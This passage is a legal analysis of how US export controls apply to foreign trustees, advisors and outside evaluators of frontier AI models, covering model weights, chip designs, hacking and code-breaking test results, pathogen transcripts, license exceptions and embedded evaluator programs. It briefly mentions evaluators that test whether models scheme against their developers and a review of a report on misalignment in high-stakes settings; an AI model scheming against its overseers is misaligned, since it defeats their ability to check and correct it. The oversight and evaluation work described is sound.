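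Legion raised a related argument from sanctions law. The President cannot use the emergency powers statute to restrict trade in "informational materials", and according to the Harvard Law Review, Fable 5 and its answers arguably qualified. But Lutnick had relied on the Export Control Reform Act, and the EAR have no equivalent limit. The Review did compare that limit to the EAR's exclusion for published information and software, which also reflects free-speech values.

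Free speech protections probably help an outside evaluator more after testing than before it. If the government tried to stop her from publishing a critical assessment in her own words, it would be restricting speech in the ordinary sense. It could still object to controlled technical details in the assessment, but would have a much harder time suppressing her conclusion that a model was unsafe.

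### The holding category and later controls

BIS has a more public way to control a model at short notice. Mayer Brown suggests it could use ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items not listed elsewhere on the control list. The "Y" is a placeholder for the type of item, so BIS would list technology as 0E521 and software as 0D521.

To add an item, BIS needs the agreement of the State and Defense Departments. They must find that the item gives a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify the control. The entry lasts a year, and BIS can extend it twice, by a year each time. If BIS does not move the item to a permanent entry before the entry expires, the item becomes EAR99.

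BIS used the category in January 2020 for software that helps users train neural networks to analyze satellite images. It published the entry in the Federal Register, so every company could read the technical description and check whether its product was covered. The control took effect immediately, and BIS invited comments afterwards. The same procedure would answer much of the objection about secrecy without forcing the government to wait.

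Items in this category normally need a license for every country except Canada. A company could therefore show a listed model's weights to a Canadian trustee in San Francisco without a license under that entry, but would need one for a British or Indian trustee. Under the June 12 letter, all three trustees needed a license. The category would also not settle the dispute about hosted use, because listing a model as controlled technology does not establish that using it over a network is an export.

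To make the entry useful, BIS would have to specify which models it covers. Mayer Brown envisions common technical parameters that developers could use to identify the models that concern the government. If BIS based these parameters on dangerous abilities, it would have to decide which tests count and how high a score triggers control, decisions it has so far avoided. It could instead use the number of training operations, but that would have the same drawbacks as the 2025 rule.

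Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected more rules on the release of leading models. For now, he pointed to the President's executive order of June 2, which asks developers to share such models with the government voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. Spencer Fane notes that the executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI models. But Kessler added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not cooperate, so a developer might reasonably doubt how voluntary the sharing is.

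By early December 2026, BIS did not appear to have published any new control on AI models, in the holding category or elsewhere. Its November rule on remote computing concerned chips. No second is-informed letter about a model had become public either, but these letters are private, so BIS could have sent one. A foreign overseer therefore cannot rely on the published regulations alone. Before using an unreleased model, she should ask the company's lawyers whether BIS has sent the company a letter about it.

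## What in an oversight file is still controlled

If BIS has not sent a letter, the company has to follow the published regulations and classify each thing it wants to show. An oversight file might hold model weights, chip designs, hacking tests, conversations about pathogens and a two-page opinion on whether to launch. Several rules apply to a file like that, and BIS does not administer all of them.

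The company should start with the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of weapons and related information. Under the order of review in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 774*, anything the Munitions List describes, even in a catch-all paragraph, falls under the ITAR and need not be checked against the Commerce Control List. The company then checks everything else against the Commerce list, except for some nuclear information, which the Energy Department controls.

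### The weights

Morrison Foerster confirms that the November 2026 rule removed ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* states in section 774.1 of the EAR that an item subject to the EAR but not on the list is EAR99. The weights of an ordinary general-purpose model are therefore very probably EAR99 now. This is an inference from how the list works, since BIS does not appear to have announced a classification for weights.

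Another entry could still cover some models. Most of the list's technology entries depend on a rule, reproduced in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*, that BIS controls technology "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item. The EAR define "required" narrowly, as the part peculiarly responsible for the item's controlled performance or function. A general model may help an engineer design a listed chip, but it is hard to call the model peculiarly responsible for how that chip performs.

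A specialized model is a harder case. Suppose a company takes a general model and trains it further only to write code that breaks into computers. ECCN 4D004 covers software "specially designed" to generate, control or deliver such code, so the new weights might fall under it if weights count as software. If they count as technology, the company would have to look at ECCN 4E001 instead. Only technology and source code can give rise to a deemed export, so if the weights are software, the company could show them to a British evaluator in San Francisco but might need a license to send them to London.

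Many leading models fall between these two, because developers train them on hacking exercises along with many other tasks. "Specially designed" seems a poor description of a model that also writes poems and tax software, but BIS has not ruled on such a model.

### Nationals of embargoed countries

Even unlisted technology can need a license for some countries. The main ones to check are Cuba, North Korea, Iran and Syria. The rules for showing the technology to a citizen of one of these countries can differ from the rules for sending it there.

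Syria has the clearest rule. The EAR require a license to release listed technology to a Syrian national, but expressly do not require one for unlisted (EAR99) technology. A company could therefore show EAR99 weights to a Syrian advisor in San Francisco without a license. Sending them to Damascus used to require a license, but in September 2025 BIS created an exception for EAR99 items, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The exception does not override the rules on restricted users and uses.

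For Iran, the EAR's own requirements apply mainly to items on the control list, and the Treasury Department's sanctions cover much of the rest. Those sanctions forbid a company from releasing technology to anyone, even in the United States, if it knows or has reason to know that the technology is meant for Iran. An Iranian evaluator living in California could probably see EAR99 weights, but the company should check the Treasury rules and her visa first.

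Citizens of Cuba and North Korea are the most difficult cases. The EAR require a license to export almost anything to either country, and the sections on these countries have no sentence about unlisted technology like the one in the Syria section. Read together with the definition of a deemed export, they seem to require a license before a Cuban citizen on a visa can inspect EAR99 weights in San Francisco. A company should assume it needs one unless BIS tells it otherwise. If she has become a permanent resident of Canada, though, she counts as Canadian and the Cuba rules don't apply to her.

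China is not under this kind of embargo. Under the published rules, a company could show the weights of its most capable model to a Chinese citizen in San Francisco without a license, as long as no restricted user or use was involved. The same company could need a license to show her the design of a much less sensitive piece of electronics. BIS could correct this with a letter, as it did for Anthropic's models in June 2026.

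### Chip and server designs

Overseers sometimes ask about a company's hardware, for example to judge whether thieves could steal the weights or whether a planned training run is feasible. The detailed design of a chip the company is developing counts as technology under the EAR, but the number of chips and the electricity they use do not.

ECCN 3E001 covers technology for the development or production of listed electronics, according to the copy of its heading on Base, a site that republishes the control list. The entry excludes technology for a range of less sensitive components, so the company has to know how BIS classifies the chip before it can classify the drawings. Because the heading omits "use", 3E001 covers instructions for making an advanced chip but not instructions for running a training job on one.

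Server designs may fall under ECCN 4E001, the equivalent entry for computers. Base's *ECCN 4E001* lists five reasons for control: anti-terrorism, crime control, missile technology, national security and regional stability. Each reason applies to different countries and parts of the entry, so a company cannot tell from the number alone whether a particular overseer needs a license.

The national-security controls on much of this technology require a license for every country except Canada. The most advanced AI chips have further controls. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule restored license requirements for three groups of countries, which include China and Russia, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The requirements extend to related software and technology. BIS's earlier controls of this kind excluded deemed exports. If the new rule also excludes them,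 the change would affect a chip design the company emails to São Paulo but not one it shows to a Brazilian trustee in its own office.

### Hacking tests and the disclosure exclusion

The controls on hacking technology began in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate export controls. Security researchers raised so many objections to the first American proposal that the United States returned to renegotiate the text. The December 2017 changes narrowed the controls on software and equipment to focus on "command and control", and excluded technology exchanged to report a vulnerability or respond to an incident, according to BIS's later rule on GovInfo.

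BIS explained the result in Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022). Suppose a model finds a flaw in a web browser during a test and writes an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. BIS treats the parts of that test very differently:

- Information about discovering the flaw is not controlled.
- The exploit itself is not on the Commerce list and would usually be EAR99, though a military one may fall under the ITAR.
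- Technology for *developing* this kind of program falls under ECCN 4E001.c.
- A tool specially designed to deliver exploits or control them remotely can fall under ECCN 4D004.

A British trustee could therefore receive the working exploit under the Commerce rules without a license, but might need one to read the model's explanation of how to build others like it. BIS's reasoning is easier to follow from the position of network defenders, who need to share samples of malicious code quickly, though the result looks backwards if the aim is to keep weapons from people.

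Technology under 4E001.c needs a license for every country except Canada unless an exception applies, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure removes the control altogether, but BIS requires that the recipient be responsible for "conducting or coordinating remediation" and that the purpose be to resolve the vulnerability. BIS's examples of such recipients include system administrators, bug-bounty organizers and software developers.

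The company could therefore send the browser's maker in Germany a full account of the flaw, including how the model built the exploit. It could not rely on the exclusion to send the same account to a trustee who is deciding whether to launch the model and is not responsible for fixing the browser. An outside evaluator might qualify if the company has asked her to coordinate the fix, but she would not qualify merely because she studies such flaws.

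Most overseers do not need the controlled part. BIS does not restrict naming a product that contains a flaw, describing attackers' tactics or warning the owner of a network. A report that the model broke into nine of twelve test systems, with the products' names and the time each attack took, would ordinarily not be subject to these controls.

Running the test raises fewer problems than recording it. BIS wrote in the same guidance that running penetration-testing software from an American server is not an export, even for a client overseas. That is another sign that BIS did not previously treat remote use as a transfer of the software, though the question came from a professional running his own tools, not from a foreign customer.

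### Code-breaking results

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they were restricting access to cryptographic weaknesses their models had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) also described new safeguards to stop the models from helping develop attacks. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the National Security Agency wanted further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. Nobody has published an export classification for these findings.

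The relevant entry would be ECCN 5E002. BIS's 2022 guidance describes 5E002.a as covering technology for the development, production or use of an item's encryption, decryption or "cryptanalytic" (code-breaking) functions. Source code that performs the attack would fall under the corresponding software entry. BIS classifies code by its parts, so one testing program can contain some code in the encryption category and some in the hacking-tools category.

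Whether findings sent to a foreign director are controlled depends partly on their form. A statement that a certain cipher is weaker than experts believed is a conclusion, and probably not technology. Working attack code is very likely controlled. A mathematical proof is harder to classify. The company could argue that a theorem about a cipher is not "required" for any particular item. BIS could answer that someone building a code-breaking tool needs an efficient method of breaking the cipher. BIS's argument gets stronger as the proof comes closer to a usable procedure.

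A proof that a company withholds for safety remains subject to the EAR, though publishing it would take it outside the regulations. A cautious company therefore has more export-control work than one that posts everything online.

If 5E002 did apply, a Canadian director would need no license under that entry, but a British director would need one unless an exception applied. Work done for military or intelligence purposes could fall under the ITAR instead. If the government classified a finding, even a US citizen on the board would need a security clearance to read it.

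### Biological, chemical and nuclear material

BIS lists particular pathogens, toxins, chemicals and laboratory equipment, along with the technology to produce many of them. It does not list biology or chemistry as subjects, so a document on ordinary laboratory skills is unlikely to fall under these entries, but detailed production steps for a listed pathogen may.

Many of these controls do not apply to members of the Australia Group, countries including the United Kingdom and Canada that coordinate their chemical and biological export rules. However, BIS's strictest column for these items applies to every country. A Canadian trustee is free to see nearly all hacking and encryption technology, but a company cannot assume that she is free to see everything here. Information about turning an agent into a weapon, or delivering one, may be controlled by the State Department under the ITAR.

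For nuclear subjects, the Commerce list may contain little except references to other agencies' rules. Technology entry 0E001, for example, now only refers to the ITAR. The Energy Department's Part 810 rules cover assistance to foreign nuclear programs, including technology for reactors, uranium enrichment and fuel reprocessing. They can apply when a company shows such technology to a foreign national in the United States. The department gives general authorization for a list of mostly friendly countries and requires specific approval for the others.

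The Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear weapon design information as secret from the moment it exists, and a green card or a US passport does not entitle anyone to see it. It has been unclear whether the government can apply this rule to information that a private person works out independently since 1979, when it sued a magazine over an article on the hydrogen bomb and dropped the case before a final ruling. An AI company whose model produced such information should call the Energy Department before showing it to any trustee.

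The table gives the likely starting point for each kind of material, before any license exception.

| Material | Likely rule | Overseers who may need authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a general-purpose model | EAR99 | Citizens of Cuba and North Korea; others under an end-use or recipient rule, sanctions or a BIS letter |
| Designs of listed chips and servers | 3E001, 4E001 | Often all foreign persons except Canadians; fewer countries for some controls |
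| How to develop intrusion software | 4E001.c | All foreign persons except Canadians |
| Technology for encryption and code-breaking | 5E002 | All foreign persons except Canadians |
| Production steps for listed pathogens, toxins or chemicals | The chemical and biological entries | Depends on the entry; sometimes Canadians too |
| Design information for weapons and other military items | ITAR | All foreign persons, counting former citizenships |
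| Reactor, enrichment and reprocessing technology | Part 810 | Depends on the Energy Department's country list |
| Scores and conclusions | Usually not technology | Usually nobody |

### When a model's answer is itself technology

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that these entries apply to text generated by a model just as they do to documents written by a company's staff. The EAR define technology by what the information is needed for, and the ITAR define technical data in much the same way, so a model's instructions for building a missile part would be controlled just as an engineer's would.

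Rozenshtein reads the EAR similarly, finding that the phrase "information necessary" arguably covers a model's answers. He distinguishes this from the claim that using a model is itself an export. That claim seems much weaker, since a user receives the answers but not the weights.

Some evidence suggests that current models can produce controlled information. The Law Reform Institute tested public models from four leading American developers with the help of an expert who used to analyze the ITAR's scope for the State Department. Just Security reports that, when asked straightforward questions, every model produced information likely to qualify as ITAR technical data in at least one category of weapon. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were right, and its expert, not the State Department, made the judgment. But the institute also did not try to get around the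 models' safeguards, which a professional evaluator would do.

Published information is outside the EAR, and models learn mostly from public text, but Just Security gives three reasons why this exclusion may not cover a model's output. A model may combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published. Some of its training data may never have met the legal test for publication, which is stricter under the ITAR. And an answer to one user is not itself a publication, even if anyone could have asked the question.

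A model's answer should not be controlled if it only repeats published information, just as a page from a library book does not become controlled when someone sends it to a friend. But safety evaluators often want to know whether a model can put together information that a search engine cannot. The better a model does on such a test, the weaker the company's argument that its answers contain only public information.

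Just Security concludes that the company running the model is the exporter, because it controls access, and that the foreign user is only the recipient. But under the rule on causing a release to oneself, a British tester who deliberately draws out controlled information could share responsibility with the company. The same problem arises with a company's own foreign employees, who may use internal models with fewer safeguards than the public versions.

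### Applying this to test transcripts

Suppose a company has 300 conversations from a test of whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. The model refused in 200 of them and gave general answers that any textbook contains in another 80. The remaining 20 contain detailed steps that the company's experts consider largely correct. An Indian advisor in San Francisco wants the whole set.

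The company can probably share the refusals and the textbook answers after checking that the questions contain nothing controlled, because experts sometimes put half the procedure into a hard test question. A specialist needs to compare the 20 detailed answers with the control list, published sources and the Munitions List, in case any describe a weapon.

A model's wrong answer is unlikely to be necessary for making anything, which weighs against treating it as controlled. The company should be careful with its experts' comments, though, because they can correct the error. An expert who writes "step four would fail" gives only a judgment, but adding "because it needs a different temperature" supplies the missing technology. A marking guide can be more sensitive than any transcript because it contains the right answers.

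Scores and conclusions are much easier to share. The statement "The model answered 71 percent of the questions correctly" does not help anyone develop, produce or use a listed item, and neither does "a novice with this model would make fewer mistakes" or a chart comparing the model with human experts. A breakdown by stage is usually safe too if it describes the stages in general terms, but the company should remove any stage that names a specific technique the model discovered.

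This lets most trustees do most of their work, but the advisor must rely on the company's summary of the 20 conversations that matter most. If she suspects that the company scored them too leniently, she cannot tell from a table of scores whether she is right.

### Forbidden uses and support for weapons programs

Items classified as EAR99 can still be controlled, because the EAR also restrict exports by end use and recipient. Counsel Stack's *Part 744* lists sections on nuclear uses, rockets and drones, chemical and biological weapons, and naval nuclear propulsion. Both it and CustomsMobile list sections on military and military-intelligence users. For China, the military section applies only to items on a supplementary list, which does not include EAR99 items. The military-intelligence section, one of Commerce's grounds for the June 2026 order, is not limited to listed items, so it can cover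 the weights.

BIS also publishes an Entity List of organizations that suppliers need a license to deal with, usually for every item subject to the EAR. This could affect an AI company whose advisor teaches at a listed Chinese university. If she inspects weights for the company and keeps what she learns to herself, the company can argue it dealt only with her. If the company knows she will use the knowledge in her university laboratory, it is in effect supplying the university.

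An evaluator's owners may also matter. In September 2025, BIS extended several of these restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, then suspended the change until November 10, 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier. A company dealing with a foreign evaluator should find out who owns it and whether BIS has postponed the rule again.

Section 744.6 restricts people instead of items. Under eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, a US person needs a license to "support" any of the following:

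- nuclear explosive devices, in or by most countries outside a short list
- missiles, in or by certain countries
- chemical or biological weapons anywhere
- plants for making certain chemical weapon ingredients, in or by countries outside the Australia Group
- military intelligence in or for any country on the military-intelligence section's list, such as China, Russia or Iran

"Support" includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" one of these uses. It does not require an export and can involve items outside the EAR. An American evaluator who taught a Chinese military-intelligence unit to test models for hacking ability could therefore break the rule even if the teaching drew only on published papers. A British evaluator living in San Francisco could also break it, because they count as a US person under this section.

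Someone who does ordinary safety testing, such as checking whether a model would help build a biological weapon and reporting the answer to the developer's board, is not knowingly assisting a weapons program. The evaluator should be more careful about who else will receive her findings, especially if a foreign government is paying for them. The military-intelligence ban does not cover work for the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, because the United Kingdom is not on the list.

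BIS refuses a license to support weapons work if the support would make a material contribution, and presumptively refuses a license to support military intelligence. It can also notify a person individually that she needs a license for a particular activity. BIS can give this notice orally at first and confirm it in writing within two working days. A foreign overseer in the United States could receive such a notice, separately from any letter to the AI company.

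The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed expanding section 744.6 to cover support for certain foreign militaries, military production and intelligence agencies. The text in force in August 2026 did not include those additions, so an evaluator who advises a foreign army on AI would not necessarily need a license under this section, but still has to check the ITAR and the sanctions rules.

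## Licenses, exceptions and official answers for an overseer who is not an employee

If a company needs a license to show an overseer part of a file, it should check for a license exception before applying. It can use an exception without waiting for BIS's approval. Under BIS's *Part 740*, as it stood in December 2025, a company that uses an exception certifies that it has met the conditions, and it must keep records. If it has misread the conditions, it has made an unlicensed export.

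License exceptions mostly lift requirements that come from the control list. They seldom lift requirements that come from the end-use and recipient rules in part 744, or from is-informed letters based on those rules, so a company that received a letter like Anthropic's could not count on an exception. If BIS put a model in its temporary holding category, the only exceptions available would be one for the US government and any that BIS wrote for that entry. BIS can suspend or revoke any exception without notice.

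### TSR and STA

A company can use License Exception TSR (technology and software under restriction) if national security is the only reason it needs a license for the overseer's country and the control list marks the entry as eligible. The country must also be in Country Group B, a long list that includes the United Kingdom, India, Brazil and Israel but not China or Russia. Much of the technology for advanced AI chips does not qualify because BIS also controls it for regional stability.

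The overseer must first promise in writing, by letter for example, not to release the technology to nationals of certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, without BIS's permission. An Indian trustee who signs such a letter could receive the technology but not discuss its details with a Chinese trustee on the same board. BIS did not limit TSR to employees. It also waives a reporting duty for releases to foreign nationals in the United States, which confirms that TSR covers deemed exports.

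Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) covers more reasons for control, including regional stability, but fewer countries. Its main part applies to nationals of close partners such as the United Kingdom, Canada and India. For a release inside the United States, the company only has to tell the overseer in writing that the EAR limit further disclosure, and both must keep a copy. Here too, the overseer need not be an employee. STA is not available for encryption, missile technology or technology for many listed pathogens.

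A company can also use an exception called APP for some server designs, with limits based on the computer's performance. Under APP, a foreign national in the United States must have a valid visa if she needs one, so the company should check its expiry date.

### ENC and the individual contractor

An overseer's contract matters most for the encryption exception, ENC. Under ENC, a US company can share encryption items with foreign nationals who are "employees, individual contractors or interns" without prior review by BIS, as long as the items are for internal company use. Only nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria are ineligible.

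An advisor with a consulting contract in her own name fits this wording even if she works two days a month. BIS did not require full-time or exclusive work here, although it did in the permanent-regular-employee test it used for model weights. A trustee with no job at or contract with the company does not fit, and giving her a consulting contract could compromise her independence, just as employing her would.

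A seconded evaluator is harder to classify. If METR sends an Indian employee, the AI company's contract is with METR, not her. BIS wrote "a U.S. company" without saying that it must be the company sharing the item, so she might qualify through her job at METR, if a nonprofit counts as a company. But she would be using the item to assess another organization's model, which may not count as internal use. An AI company would be unwise to rely on this reading without asking BIS.

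A company can avoid the employment question by sending BIS a classification request for the encryption item. It can then share most encryption items immediately with people from 36 favored countries, including the United Kingdom and Canada but not India or South Korea. After 30 days, it can share ordinary encryption technology with people from most other countries, excluding China and Russia among others, if they are not acting for a government. BIS wrote these provisions for end users "located or headquartered" in particular countries, so it is unclear how they apply to a British citizen living in San Francisco. The sensible reading is that a deemed export to her is an export to the United Kingdom.

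Code-breaking technology gets narrower treatment. Once the company has filed its request, it could share the technology with a private British director, but sharing it with the UK AI Security Institute would probably require a license. A coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the National Security Agency has its headquarters, reviews these requests. A company that wanted to show a foreign director an unpublished weakness in a cipher would have to describe the weakness to the coordinator first.

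### ACE and hacking tools

According to eCFR's *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, this exception for cybersecurity items expressly covers deemed exports and does not require the recipient to be an employee. A British or Indian trustee could use it to read a model's explanation of how to develop intrusion software, which would otherwise need a license.

A Chinese advisor in San Francisco could also receive the company's explanation without a license, provided she is not acting for the Chinese government. BIS bars most private recipients located in China but makes an exception for deemed exports. The company would generally need a license to email her the same explanation in Beijing. BIS also counts government-run research institutes as government users, so the company should find out whether she is advising it on her own behalf or for such an institute.

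The limits on government users apply only to certain countries, not including the United Kingdom, so ACE is available for the UK AI Security Institute. It is not available for any recipient if the company has reason to know that the recipient will use the item against a computer system without the owner's permission. This restriction does not affect an evaluator who attacks only test systems that the company has set up for her.

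### GOV and official testers

The government exception, GOV, does not cover a private trustee. The company can use it for US agencies and for their contract support staff, but only if those staff work in a government facility or under a government employee's direct supervision. An evaluator on a government contract who worked in the AI company's office without that supervision would not qualify.

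eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* also sets out a part for agencies of "cooperating governments", including the United Kingdom's. It could cover some chip technology sent to the UK institute for official use, but it excludes encryption and cybersecurity items. An international body qualifies only if all its members are cooperating governments. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, probably does not, because Malta is in the EU but not on the list.

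The table shows how each exception treats people who are not employees, assuming the item and the person's country qualify.

| Exception | Trustee with no contract | Advisor with an individual contract | Evaluator seconded by a US nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSR | Yes, with a written promise | Yes, with a written promise | Yes, with a written promise |
| STA | Yes, with written notice | Yes, with written notice | Yes, with written notice |
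| ENC, internal use | No | Yes | Uncertain |
| ENC, after a classification request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ACE | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GOV | No | No | Only as supervised US government support staff |

### Applying for a license

If no exception fits, the company applies through SNAP-R, BIS's online filing system. Applying is free because Congress has barred BIS from charging for licenses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The company lists the technology, its control list number and the person's country on the form.

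The company attaches a letter of explanation to its license application. BIS expects the company to give the overseer's full name, date and place of birth, citizenship, address, immigration status, education and work history, usually with a résumé. It also expects the company to describe what technology she will see, in what form, where and why, and to state whether comparable technology is available abroad. The company also explains how it will keep her from seeing anything else, often by attaching a technology control plan.

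An evaluator may find it hard to describe the technology in advance, because she often does not know what she needs until she starts looking. If her description is narrow, she could have to apply for a new license halfway through a test, but a very broad description gives reviewers more reasons to object.

After registering the application, BIS has nine days to decide it, return it or refer it to other departments. The Defense, Energy and State Departments then have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, an interagency Operating Committee takes up the case, and a department that loses can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. Further appeals go to a cabinet-level board and finally to the President.

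Under section 750.4 of the EAR, the government must resolve an application or refer it to the President within 90 days. Some delays do not count, such as time spent waiting for the applicant to answer questions. If BIS intends to deny the license, it explains why and gives the applicant 20 days to respond.

A license usually lasts four years, but BIS can set a shorter period. It covers only the named person and the technology described. Typical conditions bar the trustee from passing the technology on, require the company to follow its control plan, and limit her to the stated project. She should read these conditions before the company accepts them, because a ban on discussing the technology with anyone outside the company could stop her from consulting her own expert.

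### How long BIS takes and how often it approves

BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, taking an average of 62 days, up from 60 in 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. BIS called this expeditious because it was well within the 90-day limit despite a 43-day government shutdown late in the year.

Senator Elizabeth Warren drew the opposite conclusion in a July 2026 letter to Commerce, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She pointed out that the average had been 38 days in 2023 and that BIS had processed 20 percent fewer applications in 2025 than its 2019–2023 average. She also cited press reports that BIS was holding some routine applications indefinitely.

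Both can be right, because BIS's average covers only the applications it processed. An application that has sat untouched for a year does not raise the average until BIS finishes with it. A company planning a launch should therefore allow for the chance that its application may take much longer than the 62-day average. Chipmakers and other members of an industry association reported an average of 76 days for chip exports to allies such as Canada and the United Kingdom in the first half of 2025, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

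In fiscal year 2023, BIS approved 85 percent of nearly 38,000 license applications, according to Transport Topics. The main text of BIS's 2025 report gives no overall approval rate. For China, Shepardson reported for Reuters that the government approved 69.9 percent of license applications in fiscal year 2022 and took about 77 days on average, compared with about 40 days for all countries.

These figures combine shipments of electronics with deemed exports to foreign engineers being hired. BIS's main text does not separate deemed exports or break them down by nationality, so the China figures are only a rough guide to how a Chinese advisor's application would fare. They are even less useful for a Canadian trustee, because much of the control list can be exported to Canada without a license.

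### Asking BIS for an official answer

A company that is unsure of the rules can ask BIS before applying. BIS staff answered 35,516 phone calls and emails in fiscal year 2025. A call is a good way to find out which form to use, but the company should not treat the answer as a ruling. To get a ruling, it needs to file a written request.

A company can file a classification request, which describes an item and asks BIS for its control list number. The EAR give BIS 14 days to answer an ordinary request. The encryption exception has its own 30-day period, which BIS can pause to get more information. The company can rely on the answer as long as neither the rules nor the item changes. For encryption, patches and upgrades do not require a new request unless they change the encryption or other features that affect eligibility. BIS has no comparable guidance for a model that a company keeps training.

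A classification does not settle whether a particular overseer may see the item or whether the item falls under the ITAR. If ITAR coverage is in doubt, the company has to ask the State Department for a separate decision, called a commodity jurisdiction determination.

The company could ask BIS for an advisory opinion on the planned access itself. It could describe a British trustee's session with an unreleased model and ask whether the session would be a release and whether she would need a license. BIS is supposed to answer within 30 days. Its opinion covers only the facts in the request and does not commit it to granting a license later. BIS can also change its position. For example, its June 2026 order is hard to reconcile with what it wrote about cloud software in 2014. An opinion addressed to the company itself would still be good evidence that the company had acted in good faith.

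BIS may miss its deadlines for either kind of answer. Miller & Chevalier found that BIS engaged less with the public and processed licenses more slowly between January 2025 and June 2026, partly because of staff turnover.

A company that files either request gives the government information about its model. To classify the weights of a model trained for hacking, BIS would need to know what the developer trained it to do and probably how well it performs. A request for an advisory opinion would usually also include the overseer's role and country and the planned access. The 2018 Act generally protects such filings from public release, but other officials may still see them. If the description alarmed BIS, it could send the company an is-informed letter.

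This risk is smaller for a company that already gives the government its models before launch. Other companies can reduce it by asking a narrower question. For example, if the doubt is about one encryption module, the request need not describe the model's abilities.

### A British advisor and one encryption document

Suppose a company plans to launch a model in 45 days. Its security advisor is a British citizen living in San Francisco on a visa, who works two days a month under a contract in her own name. She wants to read 30 documents about how the company protects the model's weights from theft. The company has classified 29 of them as EAR99. The other, an unpublished design for encrypting the stored weights, falls under ECCN 5E002.

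The company should separate the one listed document from the other 29, because its listing does not extend to them. The overseer can read those 29 immediately, as long as BIS has not sent the company a letter and no end-use or recipient rule applies.

The encryption design needs a license for the United Kingdom unless an exception applies. TSR does not apply because national security is not the only reason BIS controls the design. STA and GOV exclude encryption, and ACE covers different control list entries. ENC applies because the overseer is an individual contractor reading the design for the company's internal use. The company should record her contract, the purpose, the control list number and the date before letting her read the design.

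The result would change with her role and nationality:

| Overseer in San Francisco | Permission for the encryption design | Earliest she could read it |
|---|---|---|
| British advisor with an individual contract | ENC, internal use | The same day |
| British trustee with no contract | ENC, after a classification request | As soon as the company files |
| Indian trustee with no contract | ENC, after a classification request | 30 days after BIS registers the request, if BIS does not pause it |
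| Chinese advisor with an individual contract | ENC, internal use | The same day |
| Chinese trustee with no contract | License | About 62 days after filing, on the 2025 average |

The Chinese trustee would probably not get an answer from BIS until after the launch, while a Chinese advisor could read the design that afternoon. They are treated differently because BIS wrote the internal-use provision for companies' own staff and contractors, and a trustee is neither. Neither the document nor the risk to national security explains the difference.

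If the document were source code for listed encryption software, the company might not need a license exception to let the overseer read it in San Francisco. Section 734.17 of the EAR defines exports of that software separately, as sending it out of the country or transferring it to a foreign embassy in the United States. A company should confirm this interpretation with BIS before relying on it, because Congress's definition of an export includes releasing source code to a foreign person.

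Instead of the design, the company could also give her a page that names the published encryption standard it uses and reports what an outside auditor found. That page would need no license for any of these five people. It would be enough for a trustee who wants to know whether someone competent has checked the system, but not for an advisor whose job is to check it herself.

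## Organizing access for an internationally staffed oversight body

A license or an exception determines what one overseer may read, but an oversight board may have members of several nationalities who must discuss and vote on the same file. If one member may not see a page, the company can remove it for everyone, ask her to leave the room, or describe its contents to her in general terms. Arrangements differ in whether she can check what management tells her or has to take its word for it.

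### What today's evaluators have agreed to

Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what information falls into those categories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company keeps some information from the public because malicious actors could use it or because, like details of computing power and training, it is commercially sensitive.

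METR previously had weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing.

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research (which tests whether models scheme against their developers), Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (which analyzes models' internal activity). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as offering checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), source code, training data and discussions with its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes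 how a team of six worked inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce will have six weeks.

Some researchers think this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

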